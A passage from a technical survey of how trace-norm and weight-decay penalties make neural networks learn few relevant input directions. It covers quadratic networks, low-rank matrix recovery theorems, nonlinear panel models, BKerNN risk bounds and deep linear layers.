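With noisy responses, the third threshold is the largest sample size that the network can fit exactly, and it falls towards d²/4 as the noise grows. If λ is small, the prediction error peaks at this threshold, so adding observations can temporarily make predictions worse. A larger λ reduces the peak.

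Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, studied how the chance of having no bad minima depends on n, d and k. According to Erba and colleagues, Sarao Mannelli et al. found that for k = 1 only one solution remains once there are about 2d observations, and they conjectured a formula for larger k. The formula gives 1,890 observations in the example above, but it cannot be right when k is proportional to d, because a wide quadratic network can fit up to d²/4 = 2,500 observations even when the responses are random.

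The results for widths below d are less certain. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, analyse gradient descent with infinitely small steps for any width proportional to d. They find that the convex results still hold when m is at least the rank of the convex solution. In the example, their formula gives a minimum of about 44 neurons instead of 100. With fewer neurons the network needs fewer observations, down to 1,800 when m = k, but converges much more slowly. Their derivation relies on simplifying assumptions about the long-run dynamics, which they support with simulations but have not proved.

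### Moment matrices

A quadratic network can find the relevant directions even when the link function is not quadratic. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, and consider the matrix

H = E[y(xx' − I)].

If v is a unit vector orthogonal to the index space, v'x is independent of the response and of P'x, so v'Hv = E[y] E[(v'x)² − 1] = 0. A similar calculation gives Hv = 0. The range of H therefore lies in the index space for any link function. If g is smooth, H equals P E[∇²g(P'x)] P', where ∇²g is the matrix of second derivatives of g. Bruna and Hsu trace the use of this matrix to the method of principal Hessian directions, which estimates H from the data and takes the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues in absolute value.

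Fitting a quadratic network with its mean subtracted estimates the same matrix. For Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error of the prediction x'Mx − tr(M) is

E[(y − x'Mx + tr(M))²] = 2‖M − H/2‖_F² + constant.

With a penalty λ‖M‖_tr, the minimiser is H/2 with its singular values soft-thresholded by λ/4. On real data, one can replace H with its sample average and apply the same threshold, which requires a single eigendecomposition and no estimate of g. The penalty determines how many estimated directions are kept but does not improve them, because thresholding leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

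In the running example f(x) = |P'x|, the matrix H is 0.80PP', so this method finds the direction P despite the kink in the link function. The method can also work for classification. Suppose y is 1 inside a symmetric convex region of the index space and 0 outside. Bruna and Hsu explain that the inputs with y = 1 have variance below one in every relevant direction and exactly one in the others. The range of H is therefore the whole index space.

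The method fails when the average second derivatives of g vanish, because H is then zero. This happens for every odd link function, including g(z) = z and g(z) = z³ − 3z. The method can also fail in only some directions. For g(z) = z_1² + z_2, H reveals only the first direction, while averaging yx instead would find only the second.

Transforming the response can help here, as it does with the information exponent, because the range of E[T(y)(xx' − I)] is inside the index space for any function T. One can also group the observations by the value of y, average xx' − I within each group, and place the averages side by side in one matrix. With enough data, all the columns of this matrix lie close to the index space, so soft-thresholding its singular values favours directions that the groups share. But no transformation helps if the generative exponent is above two.

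The assumption about the inputs is restrictive. For other distributions, the input's components along orthogonal directions need not be independent, and the range of H can extend outside the index space. Bruna and Hsu note that one can replace xx' − I with a function of the input density, but this requires knowing or estimating that density in d dimensions.

### Other activations

An activation of degree three would require the array Σ_j η_j w_j ⊗ w_j ⊗ w_j, which has three indices instead of two. The output is still linear in this array, but there is no singular value decomposition to make the smallest penalty over all its representations an easily computed norm. Bartan and Pilanci define the corresponding sets for every degree but solve the problem only for degree two. For a smooth activation with a power series, one could collect the arrays of all degrees and penalise their squared entries.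 This gives kernel ridge regression, which is convex but does not favour solutions that use few directions. Ridge regression on the products x_i x_j has the same limitation.

Convolutional networks have a matrix to penalise because they apply the same weight vectors, called filters, to several patches of the input. If x_p is patch p, the output is Σ_j Σ_p α_jp σ(w_j'x_p), where α_jp is the output weight of filter j on patch p. With a linear activation, the output depends on the weights only through the matrix Σ_j w_j α_j', where α_j collects the output weights of filter j. The rank of this matrix is at most the number of filters. For a nonlinear activation, a convexified convolutional network replaces each patch with its kernel features and penalises the trace norm of the resulting larger matrix. This is a relaxation, because a general vector in the feature space need not correspond to any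 filter. The penalty also encourages the network to use few filters rather than few input directions.

An exact convex programme exists for ReLU networks, but it is usually too large to use. Bartan and Pilanci describe one from earlier work that has a separate pair of weight vectors for every pattern of active and inactive observations that a neuron can produce. With n observations and a data matrix of rank r, there are at most 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r patterns, which is about 4 × 10^15 for n = 100 and r = 10. The exponent is the rank of the inputs, so the bound is no smaller when only a few directions are relevant. The programme also penalises the length of each weight vector separately, so the penalty is no lower when neurons share a direction.

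Replacing the ReLU with a quadratic makes the problem tractable but changes the model. Bartan and Pilanci use 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47, which is close to the ReLU at z = 5 (5.2 versus 5) but not at z = 10 (14.5 versus 10).

Another approach keeps the ReLU but relaxes the link between the layers. In *Inductive Two-layer Modeling with Parametric Bregman Transfer*, Ganapathiraman, Shi and colleagues (2018) treat the hidden outputs φ as free variables and penalise their deviation from σ(z), where z = W'x. The ideal penalty L(φ, z) would be jointly convex and zero exactly when φ = σ(z), but they prove that such a penalty exists only if σ is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. This is because the points where a non-negative convex function is zero form a convex set. Here that set would be the graph of σ, which is convex only if σ is affine.

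For the ReLU, they use the penalty ½φ² + ½max(0, z)² − φz with φ ≥ 0, in which only the φz term is not convex. Let Φ be the m by n matrix of hidden outputs on the training data. After eliminating the weights, they write the objective as a convex function of the n by n matrix T = Φ'Φ. They then drop the limit on the number of neurons, which makes the set of allowed matrices convex as well.

The relaxed objective includes ½tr(T), half the trace norm of T. But the rank of T reflects the number of distinct neurons, not the number of directions. In the running example, the two neurons with weights P and −P give a T of rank two, although W has rank one.

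The relaxed problem is convex but still hard, because even minimising a linear function over the allowed matrices is NP-hard. Ganapathiraman and colleagues give an efficient approximation for this linear step that attains at least a quarter of the best possible value. They report that their method handles problems about ten times as large as an earlier semidefinite approach, whose computational demands had limited experiments to 200 examples. The method's solution provides a starting point for ordinary training, but it is not a global minimum of the original network's loss.

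One can also apply the trace norm directly to W, but the training problem is then non-convex. *Learning Compact Neural Networks with Regularization* (Oymak, 2018) analyses projected gradient descent under such a constraint, for smooth activations, Gaussian inputs and known output weights. The method converges quickly to the true W, but only if it starts within a relative distance of order 1/m. The trace norm reduces the number of observations needed near the solution, but finding a suitable starting point is a separate problem.

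## What is proved about recovery and prediction error

The theory of the trace norm is most complete for recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements. Fewer theorems exist for neural networks, and those for BKerNN and RegFeaL concern prediction error rather than the weights.

### Exact recovery from linear measurements

Let W* be an unknown d by m matrix of rank k. The data are n numbers y_i = tr(A_i'W*), where the matrices A_i are known. Trace-norm minimisation selects the matrix with the smallest trace norm among all those that fit the data exactly.

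Recht and colleagues' guarantee needs a condition like the one for singular value projection. For each r, let δ_r be the smallest number such that the measurements of every matrix X of rank at most r have length within a factor of 1 ± δ_r of ‖X‖_F. If δ_2k < 1, then W* is the only matrix of rank at most k that fits the data, because two different such matrices would differ by a nonzero matrix of rank at most 2k, whose measurements cannot all be zero. An exhaustive search for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the data would therefore find W*. They prove that the trace-norm minimiser is also exactly W* under the stronger condition δ_5k < 1/10.

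The proof shows what the trace norm contributes. Let D be the difference between the minimiser and W*, and write D = D_0 + D_c. The columns of D_c are orthogonal to the columns of W*, and its rows are orthogonal to the rows of W*. The remainder D_0 has rank at most 2k. Trace norms add when two matrices have orthogonal rows and orthogonal columns, so

‖W* + D‖_tr ≥ ‖W* + D_c‖_tr − ‖D_0‖_tr = ‖W*‖_tr + ‖D_c‖_tr − ‖D_0‖_tr.

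The error D, the difference between the minimiser and W*, splits into a low-rank part D_0 and a remainder D_c. The minimiser's trace norm is at most that of W*, which implies ‖D_c‖_tr ≤ ‖D_0‖_tr, so the error cannot be spread thinly over many directions. If the measurements preserve the size of low-rank matrices, any nonzero error of this kind produces nonzero measurements. But the minimiser and W* both fit the data, so the measurements of D are zero, and D must be zero.

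Random measurements satisfy the condition once n is large enough. For Gaussian A_i, Recht and colleagues prove that a constant times k(d + m)log(dm) measurements are enough, but do not give the constant. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) derives explicit numbers geometrically. The directions in which one can move from W* without raising the trace norm form a cone, and recovery fails only if some direction in the cone leaves every measurement unchanged. With Gaussian measurements, the directions that leave every measurement unchanged form a random subspace of dimension dm − n, so recovery succeeds if this subspace misses the cone. A lower rank gives a narrower cone. *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) states the resulting requirement as n ≥ 3k(d + m − k) + 1.

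The table applies this to the earlier example with d = 20, m = 100 and k = 2.

| Quantity | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the set of rank-k matrices | k(d + m − k) | 236 |
| Measurements at which the guarantee starts | 3k(d + m − k) + 1 | 709 |
| Measurements for a success probability of 99% | from the probability bound | 880 |
| Entries in the matrix | dm | 2,000 |

At 709 measurements the guaranteed probability of success is still close to zero, which is why the third row is higher. Fewer measurements can be enough in practice. Recht and colleagues recovered a 46 by 81 image of rank 5 from about 1,200 random measurements, which is about twice the dimension of the set of rank-5 matrices and about a third of the number of pixels.

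*Exploring Algorithmic Limits of Matrix Rank Minimization under Affine Constraints* (2014) points out that an exhaustive search would need only the number of measurements in the first row, a third of what the trace-norm guarantee requires. It treats the strong restrictions that every known guarantee places on the measurements as a far more important limitation. Someone who observes inputs and responses usually cannot choose measurements that meet these restrictions.

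### Noisy measurements

If the noise can take any form, more measurements do not necessarily reduce the error. For such noise, *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* bounds the error by a multiple of the noise level, and this bound does not tend to zero as n grows. *Guaranteed Minimum Rank Approximation from Linear Observations by Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2009) also allows W* to be only approximately low-rank.

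Independent random noise averages out, and the splitting argument above then gives a rate. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s, the entries of A_i are standard Gaussian, and the estimator minimises half the mean squared error plus λ‖W‖_tr. At W*, the gradient of the loss is the average of the matrices A_i, each multiplied by its noise term. Its largest singular value is about s(√d + √m)/√n. Set λ to twice this value, so that noise alone rarely justifies an extra direction. Comparing the objective at the estimate and at W* then gives

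½κ‖D‖_F² ≤ (3/2)λ‖D_0‖_tr − ½λ‖D_c‖_tr,

where κ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss in the direction D. The left side is not negative, so ‖D_c‖_tr ≤ 3‖D_0‖_tr. Since D_0 has rank at most 2k, its trace norm is at most √(2k)‖D‖_F, and so ‖D‖_F ≤ 3√(2k)λ/κ. The squared error is therefore of order s²k(d + m)/n. For the dimensions in the table, k(d + m) is 240, whereas ordinary least squares has an error of about s²dm/n with dm = 2,000. The constants in the bound are large, so the comparison is between rates.

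The curvature bound only has to hold for errors with ‖D_c‖_tr ≤ 3‖D_0‖_tr. This requirement, called restricted strong convexity, makes the argument possible when the matrix has more entries than there are observations. Whether the argument extends to another model depends on whether that model satisfies the same requirement.

### Finding the correct rank

An estimate with small error can still have the wrong rank. Bach's *Consistency of trace norm minimization* gives a nearly necessary and sufficient condition, on the covariance of the measurements, for recovering the correct rank. The estimated rank is correct with probability tending to one if λ tends to zero more slowly than 1/√n and a certain matrix, computed from this covariance and the singular vectors of W*, has largest singular value below 1. If that singular value exceeds 1, the probability of estimating the correct rank cannot tend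 to one.

The condition can fail because the penalty shrinks the true singular values and so leaves a residual. If the measurements of another direction are correlated with this residual, including that direction can improve the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. For example, let W* = diag(1, 1, 0), and let all entries of the measurement matrices have variance one. Suppose the third diagonal entry has correlation 0.6 with each of the first two, and all other pairs of entries are independent. The condition fails because it requires 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 to be below 1. Even with unlimited data, the estimate has singular values of 1 − 1.43λ (twice) and 0.71λ, so its rank is three instead of two for every small positive λ.

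In this example, the spurious singular value is easy to exclude because it is much smaller than the others. With λ = 0.01 the three values are 0.986, 0.986 and 0.007, so any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.9 gives the correct rank. Counting the singular values above a threshold is therefore better than relying on the penalty to set the others exactly to zero.

### Nonlinear panel models

Economists have extended this theory to a nonlinear setting. Panel data record an outcome for each of N units in each of T periods, for instance whether person i had a job in year t. *Tractable Estimation of Nonlinear Panels with Interactive Fixed Effects* (Zeleneev and Zhang, 2026) studies models in which the distribution of the outcome depends on the index x_it'β + Θ_it, where x_it holds observed characteristics and Θ is an unknown N by T matrix. Θ has low rank because each entry combines a few traits of the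 unit with a few conditions of the period. Logit, probit and Poisson models all have this form.

The first of their two steps minimises the negative log-likelihood plus a multiple of ‖Θ‖_tr. The link from index to outcome is nonlinear but known, and the loss is convex in Θ, so the problem is convex. They prove that the root mean squared error of the entries of Θ is of order log(NT)/√min(N, T). The proof splits the error as before. On a bounded range of the index, the second derivative of the loss stays above a positive constant, so the loss curves at least as much as some quadratic function. Zeleneev and Zhang also derive restricted strong convexity from checkable conditions on the data, whereas most earlier work assumed it.

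The second step removes the bias due to the penalty. It factors Θ into two narrow matrices and runs gradient descent on the unpenalized likelihood. This problem is nonconvex overall but convex near the true factors. When N and T are of the same order, the radius of this convex region shrinks as log(NT)N^(−3/8). The error of the first step shrinks faster, as log(NT)N^(−1/2), so for large enough N and T its estimate lies inside the region and gradient descent finds the global minimum. An earlier bound for the trace-norm step in such models was too weak to guarantee this.

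*Low-Rank Estimation of Nonlinear Panel Data Models* (Yao, 2026) allows a non-convex loss, which arises when the effect of a characteristic varies randomly between units. The rate is about the same, but it applies to the global minimum of the penalised problem, which may be hard to find. Yao also proves, without Bach's condition, that counting the singular values above a suitable threshold gives the correct rank with probability tending to one. The threshold falls more slowly than the estimation error, so it eventually separates real directions from spurious ones.

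### Why the argument fails for first-layer weights

Yao's results allow for non-convexity, so non-convexity alone does not rule out a theorem of this kind for W. The obstacle is that W is not identified, whereas in a panel model each outcome depends on a single entry of the unknown matrix through a known function, and only one matrix gives the correct distribution of outcomes. Yao's proof assumes that the expected loss exceeds its minimum by a fixed amount at every parameter value some distance from the truth.

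First-layer weights violate this assumption. In the running example, the weight matrices (P, −P) and (−P, P) represent the same function. Their difference, (−2P, 2P), has a D_c part of zero, so it is an error for which the argument requires curvature.

Considering only matrices close to the true one does not always help. For example, two ReLU neurons with weights aP and (2 − a)P, zero biases and output weights of 1 compute 2σ(P'x) for every a between 0 and 2, so the loss does not change with a. The error in the weights also has D_c = 0, because both weight vectors stay on the same line. The trace norm varies with a and is smallest at a = 1, but a penalty that tends to zero cannot replace the missing curvature of the loss.

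A theorem for networks therefore has to concern something the data determine. In a quadratic network this is the matrix M, and each output is a linear measurement of M, so the theory above applies with some changes. For other activations it could be the index space or the function itself. A theorem can also avoid the problem by assuming a starting point near the solution, as Oymak's theorem on a trace-norm constraint on W does. In panel models a convex first step supplies the starting point, but Oymak's theorem has no counterpart to that step.

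### The risk bound for BKerNN

Follain and Bach bound the prediction error of BKerNN instead of the error in its weights. Let R(f) be the expected loss of f on new data. Let Ω(f) be the smallest average of ‖g_j‖ with which a BKerNN network of any width, including infinite width, can represent f (or the constant term c, if that is larger). This is the basic penalty. They assume the following:

- Some function f* in the model's class minimises R.
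- The loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most L per unit change in the prediction.
- The observations are independent, and the square root of the input's length rarely takes very large values.

For a suitable λ, with high probability,

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ 24 L Ω(f*) (G_n + terms of order 1/√n).

Here f̂ is the global minimiser of the penalised risk, so the bound excludes error from an optimiser that stops elsewhere. G_n, a Gaussian complexity, measures how well a single neuron can fit noise. It is the expected value of the largest average of ε_i g(w'x_i) over all w of length one and all g with ‖g‖ ≤ 1, where the ε_i are independent standard Gaussians. Considering one neuron is enough because the network's output is an average over neurons, and an average cannot fit noise better than its best member.

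They bound G_n in two ways. For a fixed direction w the best g has a closed form, so only the choice of direction remains. The first proof replaces the unit sphere with a finite grid of directions. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, but only its logarithm enters the bound, which gives a factor of √d. The second proof approximates g by functions of limited slope. For these, choosing a direction is no harder than fitting a linear function, and the ability of a linear function of limited size to fit noise does not depend on d. The approximation worsens the dependence on n. For inputs of length at most one, the results are

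G_n ≤ 8√(d log(n + 1)/n) and G_n ≤ 6n^(−1/6).

Up to logarithms and constants, the excess risk is therefore of order min((d/n)^(1/2), n^(−1/6)). The first bound is smaller when d is below n^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million observations. With the constants included, it is smaller only up to about d = 400. Follain and Bach conjecture that the true rate is n^(−1/2) with no explicit dependence on d.

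The second bound depends on dimension indirectly, through the length of the input. If the d coordinates each have variance one, the input has length of about √d, and both bounds gain a factor of d^(1/4). Follain and Bach also treat a version that measures weight vectors by the sum of their absolute entries, which reduces this factor to a power of log d. However, a direction that involves all d coordinates equally has a sum of absolute entries of √d, which raises Ω(f*) by up to d^(1/4). This version therefore helps mainly when the relevant directions involve few coordinates.

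The constants in the risk bound also matter. With L = 1, Ω(f*) = 1, d = 20 and inputs of length at most one, the bound's G_n term falls below 0.1 only at about 1.6 billion observations. For squared error, L grows with Ω(f*). The theorem shows how the error depends on n and d, but it gives no usable guarantee at ordinary sample sizes.

### How the bound depends on the number of directions

The number of relevant directions k enters through Ω(f*), not G_n. Suppose f*(x) = g*(P'x), where P has orthonormal columns and g* is an average of functions g_j(a_j'z) with each a_j of length one. Then f* is the average of g_j((Pa_j)'x), and each Pa_j also has length one because the columns of P are orthonormal. So Ω(f*) ≤ Ω(g*), which means the size of the function is no larger in d dimensions than in k.

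This matters because Ω is finite only for functions that are smooth enough, and the smoothness required depends on k. Follain and Bach use Fourier transforms to prove that more than k/2 + 1 square-integrable derivatives are enough. For k = 2, that means more than two derivatives for any d. Kernel ridge regression on a standard Sobolev space (functions with s square-integrable derivatives) also has a rate of n^(−1/2) when the true function is in the space. However, it needs s > d/2, which is more than ten derivatives for d = 20, and it cannot exploit the low-dimensional structure.

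The BKerNN bound avoids an exponential dependence on dimension, but for fixed d its exponent of 1/2 is lower than the best one could hope for. With k = 2 and s = 3, for example, the k-dimensional rate for squared error is n^(−3/4).

Follain and Bach's bound for RegFeaL also falls as 1/√n under mild assumptions on the inputs, but contains the exponential factor described earlier. For d = 20 and ρ = 1/2, that factor is 1,024, while √d in the BKerNN bound is about 4.5.

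### Wide networks adapt without a trace norm

The calculation that gives Ω(f*) ≤ Ω(g*) does not use the trace norm. It also works for an ordinary ReLU network with infinitely many neurons, input weights of fixed length and bounded biases, when the penalty is the sum of the absolute output weights |η_j|. Replacing a_j with Pa_j again leaves this penalty unchanged. Follain and Bach credit Bach (2017) with showing that such networks adapt to a low-dimensional index space.

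An l1 penalty on the output weights is essential here because it allows the network to concentrate its output weight on a few neurons, and hence on neurons in the relevant directions. Penalising the squares of the output weights instead, with a fixed distribution of input weights, turns the problem into kernel ridge regression on a strictly smaller space of functions.

The result concerns statistics, not computation. The problem is convex in the distribution of neurons, but a descent method has to find a new neuron that best fits the current residual, and this search over directions in d dimensions is non-convex. Bach left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve the same guarantee. A simpler penalty already removes d from the exponent, so adding the trace norm is justified only if it gives smaller errors at moderate n, easier optimisation or better estimates of the directions.

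### What the trace norm could add

Follain and Bach leave risk bounds for the feature penalty, BKerNN's version of the trace norm, to future work. A partial answer follows from comparing the two penalties. The average length of the weight vectors is at most their root mean square length, which is at most the trace norm divided by √m:

(1/m) Σ_j ‖w_j‖ ≤ ‖W‖_F/√m ≤ ‖W‖_tr/√m.

The feature penalty is therefore never smaller than the basic one. Let Q(f) be the smallest value of ½θ'Kθ plus the feature penalty over all ways of representing f. Every function with Q(f) ≤ D also has a basic penalty of at most D. Suppose an estimator minimises the empirical risk over functions with Q(f) ≤ D and a constant term no larger than D. If f* is one of these functions, the estimator's excess risk is at most of order LD(G_n + 1/√n), by the same complexity bound.

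The stricter penalty is not much larger than the basic one. If f* has k relevant directions and the network has enough neurons, one can choose weight vectors of equal length in the index space, and Q(f*) is then at most k^(1/4) times the basic penalty. That factor is 1.19 for k = 2 and 2 for k = 16.

However, this argument cannot show that the trace norm improves prediction, because the Gaussian complexity is the same for both penalties. The penalties agree for functions of a single direction, so the set with Q(f) ≤ D still contains every function g(w'x) with ‖g‖ ≤ D, and these functions alone determine the complexity. A proof of improvement would have to use more information, for instance that the estimate is already close to f* and depends on few directions. The argument also assumes a global minimum, which the feature penalty makes harder to guarantee.

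It is more plausible that the feature penalty improves estimates of the directions, but only for one kind of error. Suppose all m neurons have weight vector P, and one of them gains a small component t in an orthogonal direction. For large m, the feature penalty rises by about t/(2√m) and the basic penalty by about t²/(4m). The feature penalty can therefore set this component exactly to zero, while the basic penalty barely affects it.

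Suppose every neuron gains the same component t. The matrix W still has rank one, and both penalties grow only as t². The trace norm thus removes directions that a few neurons have picked up from noise, but does little to correct an error that all neurons share. The accuracy of the estimated index space still depends on the data and the loss. Follain and Bach prove no recovery result for that space, because such results usually need strong assumptions about the input distribution.

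## Weight decay on extra linear layers as a trace-norm penalty

BKerNN explicitly adds a trace-norm term to its objective. The same penalty can arise from ordinary weight decay if the network has extra linear layers before its ReLU layer. Parkinson and colleagues study which functions such networks can represent with small weights. Their theorems concern which function weight decay selects among those that fit the data equally well, but do not bound the prediction error.

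The network is f(x) = Σ_j η_j σ(w_j'x + b_j) + c, but its first-layer weight matrix is now a product, W = W_1 W_2 ... W_(L−1). The matrix W_1 has d rows, W_(L−1) has m columns, and the layers between them can have any width. The output weights count as one more layer, so L = 2 is an ordinary network and L = 3 has one extra linear layer. A product of matrices is just another matrix, so the extra layers do not let the network compute any new functions. They only change how large the weights must be. Weight decay adds λ times

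(1/L)(‖η‖² + ‖W_1‖_F² + ... + ‖W_(L−1)‖_F²)

to the empirical risk, where η is the vector of output weights. The biases carry no penalty.

### From squared weights to singular values

For a fixed W, the network can factor the matrix in whichever way makes the penalty smallest. With two factors, the smallest value of half the sum of squares is the trace norm, as an earlier section showed. With p factors,

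min (1/p)(‖W_1‖_F² + ... + ‖W_p‖_F²) = σ_1^(2/p) + ... + σ_r^(2/p),

where the σ_i are the singular values of W. To attain the minimum, give every factor the singular values σ_i^(1/p) and line up the singular vectors of neighbouring factors. Each squared norm then equals the right-hand side.

Hölder's inequality for singular values shows that no factorisation does better. Write ‖A‖_(s) for the Schatten-s quasi-norm, the l_s quasi-norm of the singular values of A. If 1/s = 1/s_1 + 1/s_2, then ‖AB‖_(s) ≤ ‖A‖_(s_1) ‖B‖_(s_2). Applying this repeatedly, with exponent 2 for each factor, gives

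‖W‖_(2/p) ≤ ‖W_1‖_F × ... × ‖W_p‖_F.

Raising both sides to the power 2/p turns the left side into the sum of the σ_i^(2/p) and the right side into the geometric mean of the squared norms, which is at most their average. If W is the single number 8, the average squared norm is at least 8 with two factors, but only (4 + 4 + 4)/3 = 4 with three factors of 2.

Setting p = L − 1 turns weight decay on the whole network into the penalty

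(1/L)‖η‖² + ((L−1)/L) Σ_i σ_i^q, with q = 2/(L−1).

For L = 3, q is 1 and the penalty is ⅓‖η‖² + ⅔‖W‖_tr. One extra linear layer thus produces exactly the trace norm, along with the penalty on the output weights needed to fix the scale of a ReLU network. For L = 2, the formula reduces to ordinary weight decay. For L above 3, q is below 1 and the sum is closer to the rank, but it is no longer convex in W. At L = 5, for example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have a sum of 1, but their average has a sum of 1.41. The training problem as a whole is non-convex even at L = 3.

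### What ordinary weight decay favours

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, worked out the case L = 2. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the function unchanged, and

½(‖w_j‖² + η_j²) ≥ |η_j| ‖w_j‖,

with equality when the two terms on the left are equal. Weight decay on an ordinary network is therefore the same as a penalty on Σ_j |η_j| with every input vector scaled to length one. This l1 penalty can favour few neurons, but it ignores the angles between them.

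Neyshabur and colleagues noticed that test error kept falling as they widened networks beyond the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. By analogy with low-trace-norm matrix factorisation, they suggested that the size of the weights, rather than the number of neurons, limits what a network learns. A ReLU between the two factors breaks the equivalence between weight decay and the trace norm, but placing a second linear layer before the ReLU restores it for W.

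### Bounds in terms of the function

The representation cost R_L(f) is the smallest weight decay penalty, in the scaled form above, with which an L-layer network of this kind can represent f. Let r be the index rank of f, and let σ_k(f) be the square roots of the eigenvalues of its gradient outer product matrix C_f. The main theorem of Parkinson and colleagues is that R_L(f) is

- at least Σ_k σ_k(f)^(2/L),
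- at least R_2(f)^(2/L), and
- at most r^((L−2)/L) R_2(f)^(2/L).

The upper bound follows from two facts. First, the network can represent f with a weight matrix of rank r without raising any singular value, as the first section explained. Second, for a matrix W of rank r, Σ_i σ_i^q is at most r^(1−q/2) ‖W‖_F^q, with equality when its non-zero singular values are equal.

The bound involving σ_k(f) comes from the formula C_f = W D H D W', where D holds the output weights and H the probabilities that pairs of neurons are both active. Let T be any diagonal matrix with positive entries whose squares sum to one. The singular values of C_f^(1/2) are those of the product (W D T⁻¹)(T H^(1/2)). The squared Frobenius norm of T H^(1/2) is a weighted average of probabilities, so it is at most 1. Hölder's inequality then gives ‖C_f^(1/2)‖_(2/L) ≤ ‖W D T⁻¹‖_(2/(L−1)). Raising the right side to the power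 2/L and minimising over T gives the penalty for this representation of f after the best rescaling of its neurons.

For a function of one direction, the upper and lower bounds coincide, so R_L(f) = R_2(f)^(2/L). The running example f(x) = |P'x| has representation cost 2 in an ordinary network, 1.59 with one extra linear layer and 1.17 at L = 9. Any positive number raised to the power 2/L tends to 1 as L grows, so the sum Σ_k σ_k(f)^(2/L) tends to r, the number of non-zero σ_k(f). The upper bound also tends to r, so the representation cost tends to the index rank. At L = 2, the theorem gives tr(C_f^(1/2)) ≤ R_2(f), where the left side is the gradient penalty behind RegFeaL. Ordinary weight decay therefore loosely limits the number of directions.

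A trained network rarely has singular values of exactly zero, so it is more useful to count the directions with σ_k(f) above some threshold ε. This count is the effective index rank. Let I_s be the smallest R_2 cost of any function of at most s directions that fits the training data exactly, and let f̂ be the exact fit with the smallest R_L cost. If t of the σ_k(f̂) exceed ε, the theorem gives

t ε^(2/L) ≤ R_L(f̂) ≤ s^((L−2)/L) I_s^(2/L), and hence t ≤ s (I_s/(εs))^(2/L).

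This holds for every s, whether or not the data come from a multiple-index model. If the data come from a function that depends on k directions and has finite R_2 cost, then for large enough L at most k directions exceed the threshold, for any sample size. The same bound, multiplied by 1 + α, holds for an exact fit whose cost is within a factor 1 + α of the minimum and for a near-minimiser of the squared error plus λR_L.

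### Three points that separate the two penalties

Three observations are enough to show the difference between L = 2 and L = 3. The input (0, 0) has the label 0, and the inputs u = (cos φ, sin φ) and v = (−cos φ, sin φ) both have the label 1, where φ is below 30 degrees. Two simple functions fit them:

- f_1(x) = |x_1|/cos φ, which varies in one direction;
- f_2(x) = σ(u'x) + σ(v'x), which varies in two.

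Under ordinary weight decay, f_2 has a penalty of 2, which is lower than f_1's penalty of 2/cos φ. No fit has a penalty below 2, because every fit satisfies f(u) + f(v) − 2f(0) = 2, and a neuron with input weights of length one and an output weight of 1 or −1 contributes at most 1 to this sum. This bound of 1 depends on the limit on φ, since a neuron that is active at both u and v, but not at the origin, contributes at most 2 sin φ, which is below 1 only for angles below 30 degrees. Parkinson and colleagues also prove that f_2 is the only fit with a penalty of 2.

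At L = 3, suppose both output weights equal s. To represent f_2, the input vectors must be u/s and v/s, so W has singular values √2 cos φ/s and √2 sin φ/s. The penalty is then

⅔(s² + A/s), with A = √2(cos φ + sin φ).

The penalty is smallest at s³ = A/2, where it equals 4^(1/3)(cos φ + sin φ)^(2/3). For the one-direction fit f_1, the matrix W has rank one and A = √2/cos φ, so the smallest penalty is 4^(1/3)(1/cos φ)^(2/3). This is lower whenever 1/cos φ is below cos φ + sin φ, which holds for every angle between 0 and 45 degrees. The table gives the penalties for φ = 15 degrees.

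| L | q | Cost of f_2 (two directions) | Cost of f_1 (one direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1.82 | 1.34 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 1.87 | 1.18 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A wider network could not represent f_2 with a lower penalty. It would still need neurons with kinks along the same two lines, and splitting these into parallel copies or adding other neurons would not reduce the penalty.

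Fits between f_1 and f_2 show how the trace norm removes the second direction. Tilt the two weight vectors to an angle ψ above the horizontal, with ψ between 0 and φ, and rescale them so that the function still fits. The cost at L = 2 is 2/cos(φ − ψ), which falls steadily as ψ rises to φ. The cost at L = 3 is

(2(cos ψ + sin ψ)/cos(φ − ψ))^(2/3),

which rises with ψ from the start. Within this family the minimum is at exactly ψ = 0, for the same reason that soft-thresholding produces exact zeros.

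The bound on effective index rank is more conservative than this direct comparison. If the input distribution is symmetric under rotation, the smaller σ_k(f_2) is above sin φ, which is 0.26 when φ is 15 degrees. With 0.26 as the threshold, the bound guarantees that the fit with the smallest penalty has only one direction above the threshold when L is at least 7.

### Parity

A second example shows that the gap can grow with the dimension. The inputs are all 2^d vectors with entries 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the entries. The sum of the entries determines how many are −1, and therefore the label, so a sawtooth function of one direction fits the data. Along a unit vector in that direction, neighbouring values of the sum are 2/√d apart and the labels alternate between 1 and −1. The sawtooth has slopes of √d and −√d and about d kinks, each changing the slope by 2√d, so its R_2 value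 is about 2d^(3/2), or 2,000 for d = 100.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a proof by Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford that every one-direction fit has a weight-decay penalty on the order of d^(3/2), while some network using more directions has a penalty only on the order of d. For large d, ordinary weight decay therefore never selects a one-direction fit. With enough linear layers, the fit with the smallest penalty has an effective index rank of one, but the bound may require many layers, such as L = 29 for d = 100 and a threshold of 0.1.

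Both kinds of fit are perfect on the 2^d training inputs, which are all the inputs on which parity is defined. The example therefore shows which function each penalty prefers, but not that the one-direction fit predicts better.

### Too many layers for the sample

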